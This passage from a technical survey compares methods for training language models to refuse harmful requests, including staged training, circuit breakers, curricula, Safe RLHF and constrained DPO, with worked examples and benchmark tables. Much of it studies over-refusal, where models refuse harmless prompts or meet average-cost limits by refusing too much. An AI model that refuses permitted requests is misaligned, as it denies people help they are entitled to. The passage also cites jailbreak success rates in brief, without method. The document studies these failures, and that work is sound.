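Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, took this approach further with a model of 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at a time. They report that a good order greatly reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it as the number of tasks grows. They also moved instruction-following training to the front. This training still damaged chat quality, but their new preference training hardly affected instruction following, so they did the preference training later to repair the damage. They argue that the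 best order depends on the model and its data.

In version 2, Yang and colleagues brought back joint training in one stage, with a blend of 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output. They combined these tasks because they saw no interference between them and because the answers took similar amounts of time to generate and check. They kept long-document training separate because adding other domains to it lowered unrelated scores.

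They also added a stage to recover lost skills, called *on-policy distillation*. The model being trained writes an answer, and a teacher from the same training run assigns a probability to each token. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the model does, and less likely if the probability is lower. The three teachers covered mathematics, human preferences, and the tasks of the earlier reinforcement learning stages. The mathematics teacher was the model after SFT, before any reinforcement learning. In a test on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 91.0 after 25 steps.

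Distillation adds a way to restore the first objective, which training in separate stages otherwise lacks. It is a form of joint training, because one stage pulls the model towards several earlier versions of itself at once. The later preference stage also included a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, a penalty that version 1 had dropped.

### Refusal in the Nemotron stages

Both versions mix refusal training with other training instead of giving it a separate stage. In version 1, the SFT data includes safety examples, and the human-preference stage covers both harmlessness and helpfulness. In version 2, the SFT data includes 4,000 examples meant to teach appropriate refusals, alongside more than nine million general chat examples, and the preference training includes a set of synthetic safety prompts. Both versions then go through several more stages of training on other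 skills.

The reasons Wang and colleagues give for the lack of forgetting apply only weakly to refusal. A model solving mathematics problems has nothing to refuse, so it neither practises refusing nor earns any reward for it. Distinct prompts may protect its refusals, but the results from preference training suggest that an unrelated second objective can still do damage. Neither paper includes a refusal benchmark in its main results, so a model could have lost some of its refusals during the coding stages, or begun to refuse harmless requests, without any change in the reported scores.

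## Curricula that change the weights or the difficulty over time

A curriculum can gradually shift the weights between objectives or raise the difficulty of one objective's examples, whereas staged training switches objectives in a single step. It can also add a preparatory stage that teaches the model to tell harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes before it learns to refuse.

Any lasting benefit of a curriculum depends on how much of the early training the final model retains. If the loss is convex, as in the toy problem, and training runs to convergence, the final model depends only on the weights and data in use at the end.

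### Ramping the weights

The best-known ramp comes from circuit breakers, a method meant to stop a model partway through a harmful answer even if an attacker has got past its refusals. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained on the loss

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_S + α(t/2T) L_C,

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. The suppression loss L_S applies to harmful text. It is the cosine between the model's internal activations and those of the original model, or zero if the cosine is negative. Training therefore turns the activations away from the ones that produced harmful answers, and stops pushing once they are at right angles. The capability loss L_C is the distance between the new and original activations on text that the model should handle as before, such as ordinary conversations and, for Llama, existing refusals.

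The suppression loss starts with a weight of α and the capability loss with a weight of 0. Halfway through training, the weights are 0.75α and 0.25α, and at the end both are 0.5α. Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps, with α = 5 for Mistral-7B and α = 10 for Llama-3-8B. Since α multiplies both losses, it doesn't affect their balance.

The only stated reason for the ramp is to balance the two objectives. Starting with a low capability weight makes sense, because the model is still identical to the original and hasn't lost any capabilities.

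In the toy problem, the same ramp pulls θ towards a target that moves from 1 to 0. Starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, θ reaches 0.06 after a 150-step run. Suppression had three quarters of the total weight over the run, and constant weights of 3:1 would have led to 0.5. The ramp ends close to where constant equal weights would because the effect of the early steps has faded. A ten-step run ends at 0.24, so a ramp can affect the result when training is short.

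A ramp might also affect the final model in circuit breakers, because L_S is flat once the activations are at right angles. Many different models minimize it, and the early steps may determine which of them training reaches. But Zou and colleagues varied only the training data and the form of the suppression loss in their ablations. They never compared the ramp with constant weights, so their results support the method as a whole but don't show whether the ramp helps.

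Those results were strong for 2024. Llama-3-8B's average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in tests that mostly used attacks, while its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, barely changed (8.05 to 8.00). The model refused 6.2% of 500 non-toxic requests from real users, up from 2.2%. XSTest could not measure over-refusal because its prompts were in the training data.

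*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on borderline prompts. It used the same kind of ramp and added components to circuit breakers one at a time. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. ActorAttack spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation.

| Training | ActorAttack success | XSTest refused | OR-Bench refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
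| Circuit breakers, single-turn harmful data | 36.5% | 12.0% | 14.3% |
| Adding harmful conversations | 16.5% | 23.6% | 36.0% |
| Adding borderline prompts with helpful answers | 15.0% | 14.0% | 11.7% |
| Adding a separation loss | 16.5% | 8.4% | 8.0% |

The separation loss pushes the activations for refusals toward right angles with those for borderline prompts. Together with the borderline data, it cuts over-refusal on OR-Bench from 36% to 8% without reducing protection against this attack. Some of that gain comes from training on borderline prompts from the same collection as the test, but over-refusal also drops substantially on XSTest. The data and losses clearly have a large effect on the refusal boundary, regardless of how much the ramp contributes.

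Over-refusal also kept rising during training, even though the ramp shifted weight towards capability. The later steps evidently did not undo the damage from the earlier ones.

The balance can also be fragile. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that small changes in the settings of circuit breakers can shift it in either direction, and that gains in suppression can abruptly reverse within a run. The paper attributes this to the method removing general representations that harmless text also needs, which capability training then restores. A rising capability weight could plausibly make such reversals more likely.

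### What ordering by difficulty can achieve in theory

Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021) analyzed how the order of training examples affects a simple classifier in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*. In their main setting, only half of the input features affect the right answer. The other half vary little in easy examples and a lot in hard ones, so easy examples make it clearer which features to ignore.

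Putting easy examples first sped up learning but barely improved final accuracy when the classifier trained on each example only once. It had no benefit when the classifier trained on each group of examples until the loss settled, because only the last group determined the result.

They restored a lasting benefit by adding a penalty for moving away from the parameters reached in the previous phase, the same form of penalty as Lisa's. With a well-tuned penalty, easy-first training nearly always beat hard-first training, and both usually beat shuffling. Part of the gain must therefore come from training in linked phases rather than from starting with easy examples. When most features were relevant, splitting the data into phases could do more harm than good.

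### An easy-to-hard curriculum for refusal

DPO's reference model can link phases in a similar way. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used it in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* to build a curriculum called Staged-Competence. Its preference pairs contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one, so the curriculum orders the suppression data and has no separate capability objective.

To score a pair's difficulty, they first let the untrained model answer the prompt. A small language model then turns this answer ŷ, the safe answer y⁺ and the unsafe answer y⁻ into vectors that represent their meaning, and the score is

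m = cos(ŷ, y⁺) − cos(ŷ, y⁻).

If the model's answer has a cosine of 0.7 with the safe answer and 0.4 with the unsafe one, m is 0.3 and the pair is fairly easy. If the cosines are 0.3 and 0.8, m is −0.5 and the pair is hard.

Training then follows these steps:

1. Sort the pairs from easy to hard and split them into three equal groups.
2. Train on the easiest group, starting with its easiest pairs and steadily widening the pool. After a share s of the stage, the easiest √s of the group is available, so half of it is in use a quarter of the way through.
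3. Make the trained model the new reference model and move on to the next group.

The researchers trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the built-in refusals. They also compared three simpler curricula. The table shows the share of harmful responses, averaged over the three models and three sets of harmful prompts that differ from the training data.

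| Method | Order of examples | Reference model | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | Fixed | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, random within each | Updated | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | One widening pool | Fixed | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, widening pool in each | Updated | 9.9% |

Staged-Competence cut harmful responses by 13.6 points compared with standard DPO. It also cut the average success rate across five kinds of attack from 37.4% to 20.9%. These results are averages over three training runs per model, and Staged-Competence did better than standard DPO for every model, prompt set and attack. The experiment controlled when the model saw each example, unlike the Arabic comparison of file orders, in which default shuffling interfered.

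### Other explanations for the gain

The widening pool accounts for much of the improvement, but it changes how often the model sees each pair as well as the order. Easy pairs are available for longer and come up more often while the pool is small. If d is a pair's rank from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), the model sees it about 2(1 − d) times as often as under uniform sampling, so the easiest pairs come up about twice as often and the hardest almost never. In Staged-Competence, the same happens within each group.

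The hardest pairs may include many with wrong labels, in which case training on them less would help regardless of the order. Bad labels were common in the source data. An automatic judge rated 82% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF safe. Kumar and colleagues kept only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs, presumably including some bad ones that the judge missed. The study has no comparison that draws pairs at the same frequencies but in random order, which would separate the effect of the order from that of the mix.

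Updating the reference model also lets training move further from the original model. Suppose the toy suppression stage starts at θ = −1, with a penalty of strength ρ = 3 for moving away from a reference point. If the reference stays at −1, training settles at −0.5 however long it runs. If the reference is updated twice, training reaches 0.16 after three stages. A weaker penalty could take a single stage just as far, but Kumar and colleagues used the same penalty strength (β = 0.1) for every method.

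Some of Staged-Competence's advantage over standard DPO may come from stronger training. It separated safe from unsafe answers by a margin about 2.5 times as large, and its accuracy on MMLU was 0.9 to 3.0 points lower. On Yi, the researchers had to shorten the stages because too much preference training had slightly damaged the quality of the model's answers. A fair test would tune β and the length of training for standard DPO, then compare the methods at equal MMLU scores.

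The curriculum's effect on the refusal boundary is also unclear. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 0.1% to 0.3% on Llama, stayed at zero on Qwen and fell from 1.6% to 1.1% on Yi. With rates this low, XSTest has little room to show an improvement and might miss moderate damage.

Developers whose models already refuse well have less to gain. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the original models, with their refusals intact, the largest drop in harmful responses was from 6.7% to 3.8%, and several rates were already at or near zero.

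### How refusal spreads to harmless prompts

A preparatory stage is meant to change how refusal training generalises. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) first tracked how refusal spreads during ordinary SFT on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 toxic prompts with safe responses. They measured refusal by adding up the probabilities the model gave to a list of typical refusal phrases.

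Early in training, this total reached about 10% on Qwen2.5-1.5B for a request to describe how a hurricane forms. The figure covers a single prompt and counts overlapping phrases more than once, such as "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with," so it is not the share of ordinary requests that the model refused. The same model's refusal probability also rose sharply across 300 ordinary prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, the total for the hurricane prompt fluctuated only slightly.

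To explain the spread, they use an approximation for how one training step on a prompt x with answer y changes the model's response to another prompt x′:

Δ log p(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y).

Here G measures how far the model's prediction for x is from the target, and A converts changes in the model's raw scores for each possible next token into changes in log probability. K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′)∇z(x)ᵀ multiplies the gradients of those raw scores, z, for the two prompts. If the scores for both prompts depend on the parameters in a similar way, K is large, and teaching the model to refuse one prompt also teaches it to refuse the other.

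Suppose a model refuses each prompt 2% of the time, and training raises the log-odds of refusing a toxic prompt by 5, which brings its refusal rate to 75%. If a borderline prompt receives 80% of that increase, the model will refuse it 53% of the time, compared with 13% if it receives only 40%. Lowering the similarity between toxic and borderline prompts would therefore sharpen the refusal boundary.

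Lu, Xu and colleagues estimated K for small samples of toxic, borderline and ordinary prompts. The similarity between toxic and borderline prompts stayed high throughout SFT, so refusal training alone evidently did not teach the model to treat them differently.

The measure is rough in two ways. It covers only the first token of the answer, and it divides the size of K(x′, x) by that of K(x′, x′), which means a prompt with large gradients can look similar to every other prompt. This second flaw may be why borderline prompts appeared more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts did to each other. The researchers tentatively attribute that result to flaws in pretraining.

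### Separating the prompts before refusal training

The added stage, called DCR, trains the model's intermediate activations to differ between 250 borderline prompts from XSTest and 500 toxic ones. Its loss pulls activations from the same group together and pushes those from different groups apart, with more weight on pairs that are still far from that goal. The layers after the layer whose activations are trained stay frozen. The stage takes less than a minute of GPU time, and the usual refusal training follows.

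The theoretical argument for this stage relies on a proof that uses an inequality in the wrong direction. Lu, Xu and colleagues state that the size of K is at most a weighted product of the two prompts' activations, plus a small remainder. This limit can't hold in general, because the product can be negative and the size of K can't. Their measurements give better support, showing that the similarity between toxic and borderline prompts fell substantially after the stage.

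The table compares ordinary SFT, SFT with borderline XSTest prompts added to the training data, and SFT after the contrastive stage. "Safe answers" is the share of responses to 938 toxic prompts that a moderation model judged safe.

| Model | OR-Bench refused: SFT | Borderline data added | Contrastive stage first | Safe answers: SFT | Borderline data added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
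| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 31% | 17% | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 47% | 29% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 41% | 15% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

The stage cut over-refusal on OR-Bench by 11 to 37 points compared with ordinary SFT, while safety fell by at most two points and rose on the smallest model. On PHTest, another set of borderline prompts, over-refusal fell by 5 to 11 points. The paper's results for XSTest are even better, but the model had trained on those prompts. The size of the gain on Qwen2.5-1.5B is uncertain, because a separate table gives 7% instead of 17% for what appears to be the same setup.

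Adding the borderline prompts to SFT helped much less, which suggests that the contrastive loss matters and not only the extra data. But the share of borderline prompts also differed. The contrastive stage drew equally from both groups of prompts, whereas a few hundred borderline examples would make up only about 1% of the SFT data.

General ability declined somewhat. MMLU scores fell by one or two points on each model. Llama also lost five points on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, and six on OpenBookQA, another science test. Qwen2.5-7B improved on ARC but lost three points on OpenBookQA. A grader preferred the new model's answers to the ordinary SFT model's 52% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 46% of the time for the two larger models. Extending the contrastive stage on Qwen2.5-1.5B from three epochs (passes through the data) to five lowered this rate from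 52% to 44%.

Nothing in the later SFT loss preserves the separation, so long enough training could in principle erase it. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept answering most borderline prompts throughout roughly 490 steps of refusal training. The similarity between prompts also changed little during ordinary SFT, which suggests that the separation may last, but the researchers tracked this only in a model that had skipped the contrastive stage.

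## Constraints with Lagrange multipliers

A weighted sum requires the developer to choose the relative weight of suppression and capability before knowing what model it will produce. Under a constraint, the developer instead decides how much harm is acceptable and trains for the most capable model within that limit.

### How the multiplier finds the weight

The task is to minimise L_C subject to L_S ≤ d, where d is the limit. The usual tool is the *Lagrangian*,

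L(θ, λ) = L_C(θ) + λ (L_S(θ) − d),

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training moves the parameters to lower this quantity and moves λ to raise it:

θ ← θ − η ∇(L_C + λ L_S)

λ ← max(0, λ + α (L_S − d)).

Here α is the multiplier's own learning rate, and λ never goes below 0. Each update of θ is a step on a weighted sum with weights in the ratio λ:1, and this ratio changes during training.

Suppose the suppression loss in the toy problem may be at most 0.125. Every θ from 0.5 to 1.5 satisfies this limit, and θ = 0.5 has the lowest capability loss. The gradient of the Lagrangian, (θ + 1) + λ(θ − 1), is zero there when λ = 3. Fixed weights of 3:1 lead to the same point. The constraint therefore doesn't produce a better model than the right fixed weights, but the developer no longer has to guess those weights.

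For any given λ, θ settles at (λ − 1)/(λ + 1). λ starts at 1 (equal weights), so θ settles at 0, where the suppression loss is 0.5 and exceeds the limit by 0.375. With α = 8, λ rises to 4. The next θ is 0.6, which is safer than necessary, so λ falls to 3.64, then 3.38, and approaches 3.

The multiplier also measures how fast the lowest achievable capability loss rises as the limit tightens. At λ = 3, tightening the limit by 0.01 raises that loss by about 0.03. A developer who finds this increase too large can relax the limit.

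### Duality and its failure

The multiplier method solves the *dual problem* rather than the original one. For each λ, it finds the model that minimises the Lagrangian, and it looks for the λ at which that minimum is highest. This highest minimum can never exceed the lowest capability loss within the limit. If the two are equal, there is *strong duality*, and the λ that solves the dual problem leads to the model that solves the original one. In the toy problem both are 1.125. For convex problems, strong duality holds whenever some model is strictly within the limit (*Slater's condition*).

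Duality fails for the three models with suppression and capability losses of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). With a limit of 0.7 on suppression loss, the middle model is best, but no λ selects it, just as no fixed weights do. The permissive model, (1, 0), has the lowest Lagrangian when λ is below 1, and the cautious model, (0, 1), has the lowest when λ is above 1. The permissive model exceeds the limit, so λ rises past 1 and training switches to the cautious model. That model is under the limit, so λ falls below 1 again and training switches back. With α = 0.1, λ gains 0.03 at each update with the permissive model and loses 0.07 at each update with the cautious one, so training spends 70% of its time on the permissive model and 30% on the cautious one. Training never settles, so the model the developer ends up with depends on when training stops.

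Randomising between the two models closes the duality gap. A system that picks the permissive model with probability 0.7 and the cautious one otherwise has an average suppression loss of exactly 0.7 and an average capability loss of 0.3, which equals the dual problem's value.

A language model already randomises, because it gives every possible answer some probability. Average scores are linear in those probabilities, so mixing two sets of probabilities mixes their average scores in the same proportion. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this to establish strong duality over all possible sets of answer probabilities, assuming Slater's condition.

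A finite network can't produce every set of probabilities. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their answers, and Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the problem stops being convex when training adjusts the parameters instead of setting the probabilities directly. A large network may come close enough for the gap to be small, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

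### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this method to training a chat model on human preferences. Annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, instead of giving the usual single overall preference. This made them more consistent. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single preference.

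The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the safety judgements train a cost model. The cost model learns to give the more harmful of two answers a higher cost. It also learns to give harmful answers positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. The constraint requires this second task because it makes zero the boundary between harmless and harmful answers. Rankings alone would provide no threshold for adjusting λ.

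The chat model then writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score them. Dai and colleagues update the chat model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much one update can change the answer probabilities. The reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of −λ/(1 + λ), so raising the multiplier λ shifts weight from the reward to the cost without making the updates larger. The loss also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model and an SFT term on ordinary instructions.

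The multiplier update is

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ (average cost − limit),

where the average cost is a moving average over recent answers. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. The extra factor of λ makes large multipliers change faster. With α = 0.01 and an average cost 5 points over the limit, one update raises λ by about 5% if it is 1 but only 0.5% if it is 0.1. A multiplier that has shrunk during a long safe period could therefore be slow to react if the model becomes unsafe again.

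Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times on Alpaca-7B, collecting new attack prompts and preferences before the second and third rounds. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. The share of answers that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating, a score calculated from head-to-head results, was 364 points higher than the original model's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual scale, these gaps imply that people would prefer the final model's answers about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

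The study compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, weights of 5 or more favoured safety too much, and 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier. This is surprising, since a run that converges should match a fixed weight equal to its final λ. The best weight may lie between 2 and 5, a range the study didn't test. Or changing the weight during training may help a network that never fully converges. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

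A limit isn't always easier to choose than a weight. A cost of −3 has no natural meaning, and Dai and colleagues had to set the limit, the initial λ and α separately for each round. They also don't report an over-refusal rate in their main results. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the same alternating updates to models that take images as well as text.

### Constrained DPO and one-shot dualisation

PPO needs the model to write new answers throughout training, which takes a lot of computation. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, use DPO instead. They score each answer by its reward minus the current λ times its cost, relabel the preference pairs according to these scores, and train on the relabeled pairs. They then estimate the average cost of the new model's answers and adjust λ. Each adjustment needs another DPO run, so a long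 search for λ would use up much of the computation saved.

With Llama-2-7B and a cost limit of 0, ordinary DPO gave an average reward of 6.16 and an average cost of 12.45. Constrained DPO gave a reward of 2.90 and a cost of −9.47 with λ = 1, and a reward of 4.26 and a cost of −0.58 with λ = 0.4. Both constrained models meet the limit, but the one with λ = 0.4 loses less reward. Beaver-v1, the model from the first round of Safe RLHF, had a reward of 0.39 and a cost of −11.64, but it started from an older model, so the difference is not all due to the training method.

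Huang and colleagues criticise the multiplier update in constrained DPO because it lets the multiplier λ fall below 0. In the toy problem, suppose the limit on suppression loss is 3.125, which even the most capable setting, θ = −1, meets easily. λ then falls to −0.2 and θ settles at −1.5. This model is worse than θ = −1 on both objectives, because a negative λ rewards suppression loss and training raises that loss until it reaches the limit.

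Their own method finds λ before any training. It uses the same ideal solution as SACPO, the two-stage method of Wachi and colleagues, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor proportional to exp((r + λh)/β). Here r is the answer's reward and h is the amount by which its safety score exceeds the required average. Since the ideal model only reweights the starting model's answers, the developer can estimate its average safety from answers that the starting model has already written. The dual problem becomes the minimisation over λ ≥ 0 of

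D(λ) = β · E_x[ ln E_y exp((r + λh)/β) ],

where E_x averages over prompts and E_y over the starting model's answers. This function is convex and, with one safety limit, has only one variable.

In the example used for SACPO, the safety objective had to divide the odds of answering a harmful prompt by 12 to reach a refusal rate of 75%. If β = 1 and a refusal scores one safety point more than an answer, a multiplier of λ divides those odds by e^λ, so λ must be ln 12 ≈ 2.48. One training run with this multiplier gives the required model if it reaches the ideal solution.

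Huang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and calculated λ for eight safety requirements. They then did one DPO run for each requirement, and the models' measured safety was close to the predictions. The estimate of λ stabilised with about 600 prompts, but with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt it tended to be too high, especially for strict requirements. One likely reason is that reweighting can't make a model safer than the safest answer in the sample, so λ must rise further when very safe answers are missing. Replacing the reward and safety models with two DPO-trained models made the trade-off slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to errors in the replacements.

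One-shot dualisation doesn't adjust λ during training, even if the network falls short of the ideal solution and breaks the limit. Safe RLHF adjusts λ to the network's actual behaviour, but this can make training unstable.

### Oscillation and the optimistic method

The multiplier λ reacts to harm that has already happened. It rises while the average cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the model first meets the limit. Because the penalty is then at its strongest, the model keeps growing more cautious. λ then falls until the model breaks the limit again. This could make a chatbot swing between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests.

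Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which one player tries to raise a product such as xy by changing x, while the other tries to lower it by changing y. The solution is x = y = 0, but simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step, or about 145-fold over 1,000 steps. The average position over a run can still approach the solution in games like this, but a developer deploys the last model rather than the average.

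Curvature in the losses dampens the oscillations. In the toy problem with a learning rate of 0.1 for θ and simultaneous updates, θ and λ start to oscillate near the solution when α exceeds 1.6, and the oscillations stop dying out when α reaches 16. A small α avoids them but slows the search. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps λ within a fixed range, which stops it from growing indefinitely but can prevent training from meeting the constraint. With λ capped at 2, the toy problem stops at θ = 0.33, where the suppression loss is 0.22 instead of 0.125.

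The *optimistic primal-dual* method of Li and colleagues first predicts the next values of the model and the multiplier, then updates each using the prediction for the other. Their language-model experiments change only the multiplier update, which uses 2g_t − g_{t−1} instead of the current excess g_t. If the excess has just fallen from 5 to 3, the update uses 1, so the multiplier grows more slowly before the model overshoots. With α = 10 in the toy problem, the oscillations shrink by 22% per step under this rule and by 8% under the ordinary one. The step size is still limited, since the oscillations stop shrinking at α = 18.5, compared with 16 under the ordinary rule.

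Li and colleagues prove that the error of the latest model and multiplier falls by at least a constant factor at every iteration. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, and a starting model that gives every possible answer at least a minimum probability. It also assumes that each update can produce any probability distribution over answers.

For a real network, the proof adds assumptions about how smoothly the answer probabilities depend on the parameters and how accurately each update is computed. It guarantees only that the last model is near the solution. If the error shrinks by 1% per iteration, the remaining error can be up to 200 times the error term for a single update. That term also depends on the minimum answer probability, which is tiny for an answer of several hundred tokens. The guarantee may therefore be too loose to be useful for a language model.

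Li and colleagues chose learning rates to destabilise the ordinary method. The multiplier's rate was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and the chat model's was about five times the Safe RLHF rate. The optimistic method met the safety limit and earned a higher reward than the ordinary method. This is good evidence that the optimistic method tolerates badly chosen learning rates, but not that it beats a well-tuned ordinary method.

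### SafeDPO and density-ratio matching

Some methods avoid the multiplier loop by using a fixed penalty on harm. Such a penalty can be exact if it applies only to the excess over the limit. In the toy problem, minimising L_C + k · max(0, L_S − 0.125) gives θ = 0.5 for any k of at least 3, so the developer only has to make k large enough. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) likewise replaces Safe RLHF's changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

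SafeDPO goes further and uses no reward or cost models. It starts from pairs of answers ranked by helpfulness, each labeled safe or unsafe. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them to rank the safe one first. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, it also subtracts a margin inside the DPO loss, so the model must prefer the safe answer more strongly before the loss becomes small.

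Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive the margin from a penalty of k on every unsafe answer. Under this penalty, the ideal model's odds of giving answer y₁ rather than y₂ are

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = p₀(y₁)/p₀(y₂) · (odds that people find y₁ more helpful)^(1/β) · e^(−k(s₁ − s₂)/β),

where s is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often and people find the unsafe one more helpful by odds of 4 to 1. With β = 1 and k = 5, the ideal model gives the unsafe answer only about once for every 37 safe ones.

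These ratios determine the whole model, so training can aim to match them directly, which is called *density-ratio matching*. Each convex function for measuring the mismatch gives a different loss, and the logistic choice gives SafeDPO's. Nguyen and colleagues prefer a function that puts more weight on pairs where the model still favours the unsafe answer. On Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, their version scored higher than SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and SACPO on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

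The proof that these losses recover the ideal model covers the original data. A large k made training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues also swapped the mixed pairs, dropped pairs with two unsafe answers, and used a moderate k, a combination the proof doesn't cover. The developer also still has to choose a weight, k. On Qwen, harmlessness was best at k = 30. From k = 40, the model avoided risky topics too much and harmlessness also fell, although in theory a larger penalty should only make the model safer.

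### What a limit on average cost allows

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most 0. That was too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. A limit on the average doesn't determine which prompts the model refuses, and a model can meet it by over-refusing.

Suppose half of the prompts are harmful and half are harmless. A refusal has a cost of −10, a helpful answer to a harmless prompt −2, and a harmful answer +10. The average cost is then 4 − 4B − 10H, where B is the fraction of harmless prompts refused and H is the fraction of harmful prompts refused. If the average cost may not exceed 0, a model that answers every harmless prompt meets the limit by refusing at least 40% of the harmful ones. But a model that refuses every harmless prompt and answers every harmful one also meets it, with an average cost of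 0.

The reward discourages over-refusal, however, because refusing harmless prompts lowers it and training aims to maximize reward within the limit. In this example, over-refusal meets the limit with a smaller loss of reward only if refusing a harmful prompt loses more than 2.5 times as much reward as refusing a harmless one. This is conceivable with a reward model that ignores safety. If the training set has few harmless prompts, the reward can also do little to counteract over-refusal.

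A single multiplier also applies the same penalty weight to every prompt. If difficult harmful prompts push λ up to 0.5, then on a harmless prompt a refusal gains 0.5 × 8 = 4 points over a helpful answer, even though both are safe. The model learns to refuse unless the helpful answer earns at least 4 points more reward.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the trade between prompts *safety compensation*. Its experiments started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average cost did not make the model safer. The constrained DPO model with an average cost of −0.58 may have the same problem. Its costs had a spread of 16.7. If that is the standard deviation and the costs were roughly normal, about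 49% of its answers were harmful.

### Limits on each answer and on over-refusal

Peng and colleagues' remedy, RePO, replaces the cost with max(0, cost), so that very safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. It trains the model only for helpfulness on safe answers, and for a mixture of helpfulness and lower cost on unsafe ones. The new cost also removes the 4-point advantage of refusing in the example above, since both safe responses now have a cost of 0. However, the usual duality argument probably fails, because the new cost can't average below 0 for any model and so Slater's condition does not hold. RePO therefore uses a penalty that only rises, up to a cap.

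The table gives the average cost and the share of answers with a cost of at most 0.

| Method | Alpaca-7B: cost, safe answers | Llama-3.2-3B: cost, safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.24, 44.0% | 7.51, 41.6% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50, 90.6% | −6.92, 76.7% |
| SACPO | −8.32, 80.7% | 4.12, 53.7% |
| RePO | −13.85, 96.1% | −12.43, 91.5% |

Safe RLHF brought Llama's average cost well below 0, yet 23% of its answers were still unsafe. RePO left 9% unsafe and slightly raised the helpfulness score, while Safe RLHF lowered it. RePO also had the lowest average cost on both models, so some of its advantage may come from stronger safety training rather than from removing compensation. GPT-4 rated answers more strictly and found only 72% and 69% of RePO's safe, still the highest share for each model. Peng and colleagues' main results do not include B, so RePO's effect on over-refusal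 remains untested.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other ways to strengthen the limit. HC-RLHF requires the model to be safe with high statistical confidence, and RAD places a condition on the whole distribution of costs instead of on their average. Both control harm more tightly, but neither directly limits how many harmless prompts the model refuses.

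The most direct answer is to add a second constraint. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) trains for helpfulness subject to one set of constraints on responses to unsafe prompts and another against refusing safe ones. The constraints apply to individual examples, so good behaviour on one prompt can't compensate for bad behaviour on another. Their effect still has to generalise to new prompts. It didn't with the first safety dataset the researchers tried, so they switched to a larger one.

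Two limits may be impossible to meet together. In the harm-score example, where the mean scores for borderline and harmful prompts are 2 apart, refusing 90% of harmful prompts means refusing 24% of borderline ones. If the developer also requires B to be at most 10%, no threshold meets both limits, and both multipliers keep rising. With the means 3 apart, the same H requires a B of only 4%. If the multipliers never settle, the developer can tell that the model doesn't yet separate the two kinds of prompt well enough. A model could meet a single limit on average cost without the developer noticing this problem.

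## Switching only when a safety limit is broken

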